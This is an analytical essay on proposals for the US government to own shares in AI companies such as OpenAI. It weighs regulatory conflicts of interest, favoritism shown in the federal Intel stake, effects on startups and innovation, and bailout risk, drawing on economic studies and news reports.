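The government had no formal authority to hold back GPT-5.6. In his June 2 executive order, Trump asked companies to share powerful new models with federal agencies before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order doesn't let the government approve or block a launch. A White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models.

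Export controls give the government a much stronger power. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the Commerce Department reserved the right, in a June 30 letter, to reimpose the licensing requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. A company that knows this may treat the government's voluntary requests as orders.

The administration finished its framework for testing new models by the August 1 deadline in the order. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government should be able to block unsafe models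 under a clear and fair process set by law. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026.

Secrecy would make the government's conflict of interest as a shareholder harder to detect, because outsiders could not tell a lenient decision from a sound one. If the government published its standards and test results, they could check whether it had allowed a model from a company it partly owned after blocking a competitor's similar model. The problem would be worst when officials chose not to act, because there might be no recorded decision to question.

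### Separating the fund from the regulators

One remedy is to give the two jobs to different people. An independent fund would hold the shares, and its managers would have no say over safety rules and no private contact with the officials who write them. The regulators' budget would not depend on how the fund performed.

This would protect a regulator from the fund's managers, but not from the president and Congress, who have power over both. A rule that lowered the value of every AI company by 10% would cut about $100 from the yearly payment that Sanders's office projects for each American. Voters would complain to their representatives, who could pressure the regulator without involving the fund's managers. Even Norway's parliament suspended its fund's ethical rules when they threatened the fund's technology holdings.

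Neither American plan does much to separate the government's role as shareholder from its role as regulator. Under the White House idea, Lutnick could have supervised both the shares and the export controls. Sanders's commissioners would be harder for the president to dismiss, but their commission would be inside the Treasury. Fox Business reported in June that the administration was increasingly involving the Treasury in its work on AI security.

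Selling most of the shares would probably do more good than separating the officials, because the government would have less to lose. If a fund held all of the $42.6 billion in stock that OpenAI offered, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $4.3 billion. If the fund sold most of that stock and invested the proceeds broadly, keeping only 3% of its money in OpenAI, the same fall would cost it about $128 million.

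Another option is to have a different body regulate the companies, rather than hold the shares. On July 1 Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, to set standards for AI, and Axios suggested that this could let the government invest without regulating the companies so heavily itself. This would help only if other countries had real power in the forum. Otherwise, if the United States owned part of OpenAI, it would have the same conflict of interest as the forum's leader.

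The AI Public Option from Schneier on Security involves no shares, so it would remove the shareholder's conflict. But it would create a conflict more like the environmental cases, because officials would have to apply safety rules to a model the government had built. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, suggest several ways to make governments follow their own rules, including changing regulators' incentives and being more open about violations. Both would be useful for a public model, and openness would also help with a company the government partly owned.

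### Sanders's case for using votes to block harmful decisions

Sanders says in his op-ed, republished by his Senate office, that voting shares and board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens". A government with half the votes could stop a dangerous release from inside the company, without waiting for Congress to give regulators that power.

The bill would address part of the problem by freeing the commission's directors to put public safety ahead of profit. The directors would also probably learn about a risky model long before an outside regulator did.

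But even with those votes, the fund would still lose $150 billion if the commission's directors delayed a model and a $3 trillion company lost 10% of its value. The bill permits the commissioners to accept that loss but doesn't require them to. The president would nominate them, and a president who wanted voters to receive large payments before an election could choose people who would rather speed up releases than block them.

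Giving the government half the votes might also weaken the regulators outside the company. If the commission's directors approved a model that Commerce Department experts considered unsafe, the department would have to overrule other federal appointees to stop it, including some whom the same president had nominated. The environmental study suggests that regulators may hesitate to punish fellow public servants. If a private company made the same reckless decision, the officials judging it would have had no part in it.

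Sanders needs the government to hold a controlling stake in a company to block its releases. With a stake that large, the government would lose a lot of money if a safety rule lowered the value of its shares. A law that let regulators block unsafe models could stop the same releases without giving the government any shares to protect.

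## Favoritism and corruption when government owns shares

A government might favor a company it partly owns by setting weak safety rules. Officials can also steer customers, contracts and permits to the company, which can offer political support in return. Bloomberg means this kind of exchange when he predicts a "smoke-filled backroom". The most direct American evidence on his argument comes from the stakes the federal government already holds in technology companies. The largest, in the chipmaker Intel, is more than a year old.

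### How shares make favors cheaper

The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modeled such exchanges in *Politicians and Firms* (1994). In their model, a politician wants a company to do something that wins votes but loses money, usually to employ more people than it needs. The outcome depends on who controls the company, who owns its profits, and what the politician and the managers can offer each other.

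Suppose a politician wants a company to keep open a plant that loses $100 million. If politicians control the company, they can order it to do so. Private managers will want compensation, which the politician can provide through a subsidy or a contract. Taxpayers bear most of the cost, so the politician may agree even if the jobs are worth much less than $100 million to the public. Private control still helps, because opponents can see a subsidy in the budget more easily than a state company's wasted profits.

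Government shares make the favor cheaper. Without them, the private owners bear the whole $100 million loss and want that much in return. Under OpenAI's offer, the government would own 5% and the private owners would bear $95 million. Under Sanders's bill, it would own half, so they would bear $50 million and the public would lose the other $50 million as a shareholder. The bill would also let the government's representatives give the order themselves.

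A chipmaker can spend its next $10 million on engineers or on lobbyists. If a call from the commerce secretary can bring in a customer worth billions, the lobbyists may be the better investment, and a rival with better chips may lose the order.

Much of this is legal. Bribery requires an official to take something of value in return for an official act, and the Supreme Court reads "official act" narrowly. In 2016 it threw out the conviction of Robert McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia who had accepted about $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman, because arranging a meeting is not by itself an official act. An official who helps a company for political credit, and takes nothing personally, usually commits no crime. The backroom dealing Bloomberg describes could therefore be common without anyone going to prison. But a suspicious connection isn't enough to prove favoritism, since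 an official may have had good reasons for a decision that benefited a friend.

### How the government got a tenth of Intel

In early August 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump in the Oval Office on August 11, and on August 22 Intel agreed to give the government a large stake.

The government paid for its Intel stake with grants it had already awarded the company. Intel was still owed $5.7 billion under the CHIPS Act and $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a program to supply chips to the Defense Department. In exchange for that $8.9 billion, Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion that day, roughly $2 billion more than the government paid. As part of the deal, the government also gave up its rights to reclaim, or share in the profits from,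 another $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that week that the government's Intel shares would be nonvoting, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). But they are common stock, and the government agreed to vote them with Intel's board on most matters. It has no board seat and no special right to information. These terms limit officials' power over Intel, but they also help its directors, who can usually count on almost a tenth of the votes if other shareholders oppose them.

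The deal also gives Intel a reason to keep its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel's share of that business falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. Intel's stock was at $59.68 on December 2, 2026 (Moadel, 2026, *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High*), so the government would be buying at about a third of the market price.

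Court papers suggest that Intel's directors had little room to refuse. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) summarizes papers that WIRED obtained from a shareholder lawsuit, including Intel's notes of a call from David Shapiro, the Commerce Department lawyer whom Trump also chose for U.S. Steel's board. Shapiro warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary for the directors, he accepted that they could turn the offer down, but said that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. He also suggested that the government's goodwill could help Intel, for example with customers.

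The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as "not, in their current form, attractive to the company", and the directors approved the deal two days later.

Shapiro's reported remarks contain both a threat and an offer of help, which makes the deal look more like the bargaining in Shleifer and Vishny's model than an ordinary investment. The shareholder, Richard Paisner, calls the deal an "extortionary" seizure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A federal judge is due to hear the case on December 10.

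### Pressure on Intel's customers

On the day of the deal, Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute called it a "horrendous move". According to Fortune (2025), he saw a danger that technology companies would feel pressure to buy inferior chips from Intel to win favor with Trump.

Officials seem to have applied that pressure directly. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Trump Personally Brokered the Apple-Intel Deal* (2026) describes repeated meetings in which Lutnick pushed Apple's Tim Cook, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk to work with Intel. Trump also made the case to Cook at the White House, telling him, "I like Intel."

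Apple had a strong reason to listen to the administration when Cook went to Washington in August 2025 to argue against a proposed 100% tariff on imported chips. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry* (2026), the administration pressed Apple about Intel during the tariff negotiations, and Apple later reportedly agreed to have Intel make some of its chips. Semafor's *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal* reports that Trump's announcement of a deal surprised Intel's executives, although the companies had been talking for months.

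If these reports are right, Apple had to consider its tariff bill as well as the quality of Intel's chips when it chose a supplier, which is very close to the backroom Bloomberg described. Lutnick had promised that the government would not meddle in Intel's business, but the reports describe it meddling in Apple's. None of them alleges that an official took money, so this would be favoritism rather than bribery.

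It is harder to say how much the government's stake contributed. Presidents of both parties have wanted more advanced chips made in the United States, and Trump might have promoted Intel without owning any of it. Intel's results also go beyond a few arranged deals. Moadel reports that the company's data center and AI revenue rose 78% in a year, to $7.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Intel has cut about 15% of its workforce since the government took its stake, according to an estimate in Patterson and Mallaby's Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. It has not become overstaffed like the company in Shleifer and Vishny's model. If Trump wanted political benefits from Intel, he seems to have wanted a rising share price more than extra jobs.

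### What the Intel profit shows

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that he had made "about $50 billion" for the country on Intel, according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). The table shows the value of the full 433.3 million shares on several dates, using prices from *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (24/7 Wall St., Moadel, and Phillips, 2026).

| Date | Share price | Value of the stake | Gain over $8.9 billion |
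|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (deal price) | $20.47 | $8.9 billion | None |
| May 8, 2026 | $124.92 | $54.1 billion | $45.3 billion |
| June 22, 2026 (record close) | $140.94 | $61.1 billion | $52.2 billion |
| November 6, 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion | $15.5 billion |
| December 2, 2026 | $59.68 | $25.9 billion | $17.0 billion |

Trump's $50 billion was therefore a reasonable estimate of the paper gain in early June. On July 2 he told CNBC, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." That was too high, because even at Intel's highest price of the year, $142.35, the gain would have been about $53 billion. By December about two-thirds of the June gain had disappeared.

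The government doesn't appear to have sold any of its shares, so the gain isn't yet money it can spend. Rebecca Patterson, one of the podcast's hosts, pointed out that a large government sale would push the price down, hurting the company and its other shareholders. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks the government's stakes at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that officials were giving very little attention to how they would eventually sell.

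Still, the stake is worth almost three times what the government put in. The deal looks even better compared with the original plan, because the government had already awarded Intel the $8.9 billion and would have received no shares for it under the CHIPS Act grants. Critics who predicted that taxpayers would lose money have been wrong so far.

Bloomberg made a different objection, which a profit doesn't refute. A government can make money on a company because it chose well, because the whole market rose, or because it used its power to help the company. All three may have happened with Intel. Mallaby said in the summer that Intel's shares had risen far more than an index of chip companies, so a general boom explains only part of the gain. But shares in two other chip companies, Arm and Marvell, also set records in June and had fallen 60% and 55% by November, so Intel's rise and fall were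 partly due to the market.

If official pressure explains some of the remaining profit, that part is evidence of favoritism. Suppose officials persuade a company to pay Intel $1 billion more than a rival would charge for equally good chips. Intel's owners gain up to $1 billion before tax, and about $99 million of that belongs to the government. The customer loses $1 billion. The government's accounts would show a successful investment, but the country would be no richer and the rival would have lost an order it deserved.

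### The other federal stakes

Intel accounts for about a third of the money the administration has put into companies. Roytburg (2026) reported a total of roughly $26.7 billion across 30 deals in the late July article *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*. The other deals include $400 million for MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and the U.S. Steel golden share. The Commerce Department also announced stakes in nine quantum computing companies in a single week, but Roytburg describes these as closer to outlines of deals than signed agreements.

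Hillman called the announced deals "only the tip of the iceberg" and said on the podcast that the Defense Department alone was evaluating hundreds more.

The government doesn't publish a list of its stakes, so the most complete public one is Hillman's. Commerce is involved in 17 deals, Defense in seven, the Development Finance Corporation in six and Energy in two. These add up to 32, which is more than the number of deals, probably because some involve more than one agency. Intel has to report the terms of its deal because its shares trade publicly. Private companies such as Vulcan Elements and xLight don't file such reports, so outsiders are much less likely to find out what the government received.

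The money is also hard to track. Federal budget rules count share purchases as spending but provide little means of recording what the shares are worth later. By late July the value of the government's stake in Intel had risen to about $42 billion, and Roytburg found that no budget document showed the increase.

Congress supervised the government's shareholdings much more closely after the 2008 financial crisis than it does now. The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), through which the Treasury bought stock in banks, had its own inspector general, a congressional oversight panel and regular audits, none of which exist for the current portfolio. Even with this oversight, TARP's inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers weren't being told what banks did with the money.

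The legal basis for the government's shareholdings is also uncertain. Of the four agencies, only the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress set up to invest in developing countries, has clear authority to own shares. A Council on Foreign Relations article welcomed the Intel lawsuit because shareholders were doing "what Congress seems unable to do" by challenging the administration's reading of the law. Patterson mentioned a House bill that would create a legal framework for such investments, including those already made.

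Poor disclosure makes favoritism easier, though it doesn't show that any deal was corrupt. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, politicians are most tempted to do favors when voters can't see the cost. OpenAI is still a private company, so a government stake in it would be among the harder ones for the public to check.

Hillman defends most of the existing deals, arguing that nearly all are in industries that matter to national security and that the government has a good reason to invest where private investors won't. Mallaby questioned whether this applied to quantum computing, since Google spends almost $1 billion a year on it, and asked whether some of the companies had simply lobbied well. Hillman replied that Commerce had spread its money across nine companies, but conceded that one can "always debate why a specific firm was selected". A stake in OpenAI would be harder to defend on his grounds,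 because private investors have given it more money than they have given almost any other company.

### Conflicts of interest and inquiries

The clearest conflict of interest involves Trump's own investments. Roytburg reports that ethics filings show accounts in his name began buying Intel stock in March 2026. The White House says his children manage the assets through a trust, and nobody has alleged insider trading. The main federal conflict-of-interest law doesn't cover presidents, so he could legally own the shares. But Trump gains personally when Intel's price rises, and he has promoted the company to at least one of its most valuable potential customers.

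Congressional Democrats have been investigating whether Lutnick had a conflict of interest in a federal investment in USA Rare Earth, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Raw Story's *Howard Lutnick's son ensnared as probe into his father's dealings deepens* (2026). This is the inquiry most relevant to Bloomberg's argument, because it concerns a government investment and the official whose department makes most such investments. It does not appear to have established that Lutnick did anything wrong.

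In November, Democrats also began looking into two investment firms with family ties to the administration:

- **Cantor Fitzgerald**, which Lutnick's sons control. Raw Story's *Trump official's family hit with fresh demand* (2026) reports that the question is whether Lutnick used his office to protect the firm from losses connected with Nvidia.
- **1789 Capital**, which has ties to Donald Trump Jr. Representative Jamie Raskin of Maryland wrote to four companies about it, according to Nitzberg (2026), in *House Dem targets 4 companies in probe into Trump Jr-linked 1789 Capital*. Investigators say that companies linked to the firm have profited since the 2024 election, according to NPR's *Democrats probe whether Trump Jr.-aligned businesses benefit from government access* (2026).

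The president's political opponents started all these inquiries and have an obvious interest in finding a scandal. The November inquiries are also weaker evidence that government shareholding leads to favoritism or corruption, because the Cantor question isn't about a federal stake and the 1789 inquiry is mainly about access to government. If the suspicions proved true, they would show that officials' relatives can profit from political connections whether or not the government owns shares.

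So far there is good evidence of pressure on Intel and its customers, a documented conflict of interest involving the president, and no proof of bribery in any of the 30 deals.

### What studies of political ties have found

The recent deals are too few to show how often favoritism happens, but economists have looked for it in larger groups of companies. In *The Politics of Government Investment* (2012), Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura studied which banks got money from TARP. The program is a useful comparison because the government bought nonvoting stock, one of the forms an OpenAI stake could take.

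Duchin and Sosyura determined which of several hundred publicly traded financial firms had applied and which of those the government had approved. They also measured each firm's political ties, including lobbying, campaign contributions, directors who had worked in government, and a headquarters in the district of a House member on an important finance committee. About four in five applicants won approval. Among firms of similar size and financial health, those with political ties were more likely to be approved.

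Duchin and Sosyura found that the investments in politically connected banks did worse than the others. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that regulators chose those banks because they knew more about them and had good reasons to trust them, since the investments should then have done at least as well. The result is still a correlation, since banks' political ties weren't random, and officials were choosing during a financial panic.

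Government investments can make a profit overall despite favoritism. Under TARP, the Treasury put about $245 billion into banks and got back about $275 billion, even though politically connected banks had an advantage in getting the money and then performed worse.

*Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?* (2005), a study of Pakistan by Asim Ijaz Khwaja and Atif Mian, comes closer to testing whether ownership itself matters. It covers loans to more than 90,000 companies between 1996 and 2002. Khwaja and Mian counted a company as political if one of its directors had run for office. Political companies borrowed 45% more than others and had default rates 50% higher, and only government-owned banks gave them special treatment.

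Khwaja and Mian also compared how different banks treated the same company, because politically connected companies might differ from others in ways unrelated to favors. The advantage was larger when the politician or the politician's party was in power, which also points to influence. They estimated that the favors cost Pakistan between 0.3% and 1.9% of GDP a year.

This study is the best evidence for Bloomberg's view that public ownership makes favoritism worse, because private banks in the same country dealt with the same politicians and didn't do the favors. But Pakistan's courts, press and regulators differed greatly from those in the United States. Its government also controlled the public banks, so the study is more relevant to Sanders's bill, which would give a federal commission control of AI companies, than to a nonvoting 5% stake.

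Both studies are also about governments choosing which companies get money, and officials would do little of that under OpenAI's offer or Sanders's bill. The danger would come later, as it did with Intel, when officials could help a company the government already owned shares in.

### Favors without public ownership

Companies seek favors from the government even when it owns none of their shares. Businesses and other groups reported spending more than $4 billion on federal lobbying in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks it. Bloomberg complains that the biggest AI firms already use lobbyists to shape the rules. Even in the Intel case, Apple went to Washington because of a tariff, and the government owned no Apple shares.

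In Shleifer and Vishny's model, politicians and managers who can bribe each other freely reach the same deal whether the company is under public or private control, and control affects only who pays whom. Ownership matters more where the law makes bribery difficult. The United States is much closer to that case, so keeping the government from owning shares would probably prevent some favoritism, though officials could still trade favors using tariffs, contracts and export controls.

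Owning a stake gives the government a reason to use those powers to favor one company. Suppose the government owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, and a federal contract would raise the winner's value by $2 billion. Choosing OpenAI would add $100 million to the value of the government's shares. An official who counted that gain could choose OpenAI even if its bid was up to $100 million worse. Trump boasted about the gain on the government's Intel shares and told reporters, "I should be a stockbroker," which suggests that political pride could matter more than the money.

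Mallaby thinks Altman may be hoping for this kind of help. He suspects that OpenAI, which is losing money, wants investors to see the government as its "chief salesperson" before its IPO. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) instead describes the 5% stake as a cut Trump is demanding in return for not attacking AI companies. Altman first proposed a stake himself, more than a year before the offer became public, which fits Mallaby's theory better. But neither writer has direct evidence of anyone's motives, and a company might offer shares both to win help and to avoid trouble.

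Besides taking equal stakes in every leading AI company, the government could reduce the problem by publishing its holdings and officials' contacts with the companies' customers, which would make calls like Lutnick's easier to discover. Officials could also agree to sell the government's shares on a fixed schedule, so that they had less to gain from raising the price.

Sanders's bill relies more on the commission's independence, since the president could remove commissioners only for specific failings. But CEPR argues that the Supreme Court has now let Trump put anyone he wants in charge of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. If that applies to the commission, a president could replace its members with allies, who would control half the votes in every large AI company.

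## Competition, innovation and bailouts

When officials favor a company that the government partly owns, they hurt its rivals. Mike Bloomberg expects startups to suffer most, which is why he calls OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake "a red flag". He also predicts less innovation and, eventually, bailouts at public expense.

### How a stake could hurt startups

A rule that applies to every company can still favor large ones. Suppose the government requires a $20 million safety test for every new model. One test would cost a startup with $100 million in annual revenue 20% of that revenue. It would cost a company with $40 billion, which is what OpenAI would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate, 0.05%. If the rule keeps startups out, the large company's shares rise, and a government that owns some of them gains too. The American Action Forum expects companies to use the government's seat on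 their boards to argue for such barriers.

This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's other worry, that officials would be lenient with companies they partly own, because lighter rules would also help startups. Both could happen only if officials wrote rules that put little burden on their own companies but a heavy one on newcomers, for example by exempting models already on sale.

A government stake might also let a large company borrow more cheaply if lenders expect the government to rescue it. *Does Government Ownership Affect the Cost of Debt?* (Borisova and Megginson, 2011) studied companies that governments had wholly or partly privatized. On average, interest rates were about 0.0075 percentage points lower for each percentage point of government ownership. If the same relationship held, a 5% stake would save a company with $100 billion of debt about $38 million a year, and a 50% stake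 would save it about $375 million.

A larger 2015 study by the same two economists and two colleagues, using bonds from 43 countries, found, however, that companies with government shareholders usually paid *more* to borrow. The economists attributed this to political interference in the companies' investments. Those companies paid less only during financial crises or when they were close to distress, which is when lenders care most about a rescue. A startup without government shareholders would therefore be at the greatest disadvantage in a crash, when it would be most vulnerable.

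A stake could hurt startups in a third way, through government contracts. Losing a contract hurts a startup more than a large company, since the startup may have no other big customer. The American Action Forum adds that AI companies might choose suppliers based on the suppliers' relationship with the White House, which would harm startups that sell to the large labs as well as those that compete with them.

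### A stake in one company or in all of them

OpenAI hoped other leading labs would give the government equal stakes. If they did, the government would have little financial reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic, but it would still have a reason to prefer either of them to a startup in which it had no stake.

Owning part of every large lab would also create a new problem, because competition between the labs would cost the government money. Suppose OpenAI cuts its prices and earns $300 million more by winning customers from Anthropic, which loses $500 million. A government that owns 5% of OpenAI alone gains $15 million. If it owns 5% of both companies, it loses $10 million, even though customers are better off.

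Economists disagree about how much shared ownership of competing companies weakens competition in practice. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that investment funds' holdings in several competing airlines had raised US fares by 3% to 7%. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone reexamined the airline data in 2022 and found no such effect.

The danger is greater under Sanders's bill because the fund would have votes. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban on coordination among rivals when the commission's representatives on every board have the same goals. It points out that federal antitrust law generally prohibits one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies.

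Bloomberg's suspicion that OpenAI offered to give away 5% of the company because it expected favors is reasonable, but the offer fits other motives equally well. OpenAI's owners would break even if the deal raised the company's value by 5.3%, or about $45 billion at the March valuation. Government favors could be worth that much, but so could protection from something worse. Reducing the chance of a 50% tax by ten percentage points would alone roughly cover the cost of the gift.

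### The $200 million threshold

Sanders's bill would also burden startups directly, because it would apply to any AI company with more than $200 million in annual AI receipts. If founders and investors owned all of a $2 billion startup, crossing that threshold would leave them with $1 billion, and the company would have to double in value for them to recover. A company near the threshold would have a strong reason to hold down its sales.

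A company could not stay below the $200 million threshold by splitting itself up, because the U.S. Senate text combines the receipts of companies under common control. The threshold would not rise with inflation.

A startup's owners could avoid the tax by selling to a larger company before the startup reaches the threshold. If the buyer had already given the government half its stock, and it paid cash for the startup and absorbed its business, it appears that nobody would owe any further tax. The bill could therefore lead promising startups to sell to the companies they might have challenged.

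Startups that kept growing would find it harder to raise money, because the government would get a free share for every new share they sold. Google can now pay for AI research with profits from its other businesses, while startups depend on investors. But the bill would separate Google's AI business from the rest of the company. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* objects that this would cut off the internal subsidies that pay for AI. That would help startups competing with Google.

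The bill would not apply to some startups. Its definition of AI services covers only models that took at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023. A company that made and sold only smaller models would owe nothing, however large its sales, unless it also ran AI data centers or made chips or robots.

Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, told The Center Square that the tax could drive companies abroad. Under the bill, the government would generally still treat a company as American if it moved its headquarters overseas after crossing the threshold and its former owners held more than half of the new company. The bill makes an exception for companies that do substantial business in their new country. It would do less about founders who started their companies abroad, where the Treasury would find it harder to collect.

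### What studies find about state ownership and innovation

The evidence that state ownership hurts innovation is strongest for companies that governments control. *Firm Innovation in Emerging Markets* (Ayyagari, Demirgüç-Kunt and Maksimovic, 2011) studied more than 19,000 companies in 47 developing economies. The companies that innovated least were typically state-owned and had no foreign competitors. Raising outside money went with more innovation at private companies but not at state-owned ones. A lack of competition may explain part of these results, and American AI companies do have competitors.

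Small stakes have more mixed effects. In *State Ownership and Firm Innovation in China* (2017), Zhou, Gao and Zhao found that state ownership helped companies get money and other resources for research but made them worse at turning those resources into new products. A minority state holding gave the best balance between these two effects. The inefficiency was smaller in startups and in highly competitive industries.

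Bertoni and Tykvová (2015) reached a similar conclusion about 865 young European biotech and pharmaceutical companies. Government venture capital funds had no effect on innovation when they invested alone, but companies backed by both government and private funds innovated more than those with private funds only.

Government investors seem to do more harm when they hold board seats. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) examined about 1,000 purchases of shares in listed companies by sovereign wealth funds. Share prices rose less than they did after similar private investments, and the companies' profitability and sales growth declined over the next three years. The shortfall in share price gains was larger when the fund took a board seat. The study measured financial performance, not innovation, but its findings give reason for concern about Sanders's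 bill, which would have the government elect as many directors as it could.

The best companies may also avoid government money. In *Investing with the Government* (2024), Colonnelli, Li and Liu ran an experiment with Chinese investors and investment firms that together managed nearly $1 trillion. The firms rated profiles of possible investors, knowing their answers would affect which investors they met. On average they disliked investors with government ties, mainly because of political interference, and the most successful firms disliked them most.

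These studies don't show that a nonvoting 5% stake would slow OpenAI down, but they give little reason to expect it to help. Minority state investment worked well when it brought companies money they needed. OpenAI offered its shares as a gift, so it would receive no money for research.

### The defense industry and public research money

The defense industry, Bloomberg's historical example, is mostly privately owned, and the government is mainly its customer. The Defense Department's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) found that the number of prime aerospace and defense contractors, which sell directly to the government, had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five. Officials had encouraged contractors to merge after the Cold War. Many defense contracts repay a company's costs and add a fee, which gives it little reason to save money.

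These contractors could keep newcomers out even without a government shareholder. In 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force over its agreement to buy dozens of rocket cores from United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. SpaceX dropped the case the next year, after the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition.

The government already buys AI, so if a large customer can do this much damage without owning shares, keeping the government from owning part of OpenAI won't prevent that damage.

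Government buying has also helped new industries grow. In the early 1960s, the US military and space programs bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made. By 1968 they bought little more than a third, because the chips had become cheap enough for other customers.

Bloomberg attributes American AI companies' success to freedom from "undue interference from the government", which leaves out how much of the underlying research the government funded. The Pentagon's research agency supported AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon from the 1960s and built the network that led to the internet. The National Science Foundation helped pay for the Stanford research that Google grew out of. The government took no shares in return. Bloomberg could use this history to argue that public money can support innovation without public ownership, while Sanders could say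 that the public never received its share of the profits.

According to Fortune (2026), Chinese AI companies have to compete for customers and investment while the government provides computing power. Some of that investment also comes from the state. In 2025, Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops language models, raised money from funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou and Zhuhai. The R Street Institute, which opposes any government stake, says American labs are cutting prices partly to avoid being undercut by cheaper Chinese models. State shareholding has therefore not prevented Chinese companies from competing, although it may not be the reason they compete well.

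### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Investors may expect the government to rescue a company even if it hasn't promised to, which economists call an implicit guarantee. Lenders then charge the company less interest and watch it less closely, so its managers can take bigger risks. If the risks pay off, the owners keep the gains, and if they don't, taxpayers cover part of the losses. This problem is called moral hazard.

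Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the best-known American case. Congress created both companies to make mortgages easier to get. They buy home loans from lenders, which can then lend again. By 2008 private shareholders had owned them for decades. Their bonds stated that the government did not guarantee them, but investors assumed it did. Wayne Passmore, a Federal Reserve economist, estimated in 2005 that this assumption lowered the two companies' borrowing rates by about 0.4 percentage points.

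The investors were right. After the housing market collapsed, the government took control of both companies in September 2008. The Treasury eventually put in about $191 billion in exchange for preferred stock, which receives dividends before ordinary shares, and the right to buy 79.9% of each company's ordinary shares for almost nothing.

The R Street Institute uses this history to argue that investors won't believe Sanders's ban on bailouts any more than they believed the warning on the bonds. The history supports that argument well, but it is weaker evidence that government shareholding makes investors expect a bailout, because the government owned no stock in either company before the rescue. Their charters from Congress and their importance to the housing market were enough to create the guarantee.

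### The AIG and General Motors rescues

The insurer AIG had guaranteed large amounts of mortgage-related debt and ran out of cash in September 2008. The Federal Reserve offered it a loan of up to $85 billion at an interest rate 8.5 percentage points above a standard bank rate, and demanded a 79.9% stake in return. Total support later reached about $182 billion. The Treasury sold the last of its shares in December 2012.

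General Motors began receiving emergency loans from the Treasury in December 2008. In March 2009, when the government was still mainly a lender, it forced out the company's chief executive, Rick Wagoner. GM went bankrupt that June. The government put in $49.5 billion in total, exchanged most of it for 61% of the reorganized company, and sold its last shares in December 2013.

| | Government shares before the rescue | Public money | Ownership the government received | Financial result |
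|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | None | $191 billion | Preferred stock and rights to 79.9% of ordinary stock | About $301 billion in dividends by 2019 |
| AIG | None | Up to $182 billion | 79.9% at first, 92% at its highest | $22.7 billion gain |
| General Motors | None | $49.5 billion | 61% | About $10.5 billion loss |

The stock that AIG handed over as a condition of its first loan brought the Treasury about $17.5 billion. Without that stock, the Treasury would have lost money, although the Federal Reserve would still have made a profit on its loans.

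*Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019), by the economist Deborah Lucas, estimates that the government's rescues during the crisis cost the public about $498 billion, even though several later made a cash profit. The estimate is based on what private investors would have charged to take the same risks.

The Salt Lake Tribune's *This is a terrible way to address the risk of A.I* (2026) notes that Americans mostly rejected government stakes outside crises such as the Great Depression and 2008. In the 2008 rescues, the government took shares after the companies failed. It could demand most of AIG because the company had no alternative. If the government has to rescue OpenAI later, it can therefore get shares for the public then, without owning part of the company now.

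### Whether a stake makes a bailout more likely

Faccio, Masulis and McConnell (2006), in *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*, compared 450 politically connected companies in 35 countries with similar unconnected companies. Governments bailed out about 11% of the connected companies and 4% of the others. Most of the connections were personal, such as a politician on the board, so the study supports Bloomberg's worry about close ties more directly than his worry about government owning shares.

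The size of a stake affects how much the government would want to protect it. If OpenAI's value fell to $40 billion and it needed $50 billion to survive, a 5% stake would be worth $2 billion, a poor reason to spend $50 billion. A 50% stake would be worth $20 billion, still less than the rescue would cost. But under Sanders's bill, voters would also expect yearly payments from the fund, and a president might spend the $50 billion to keep those payments coming.

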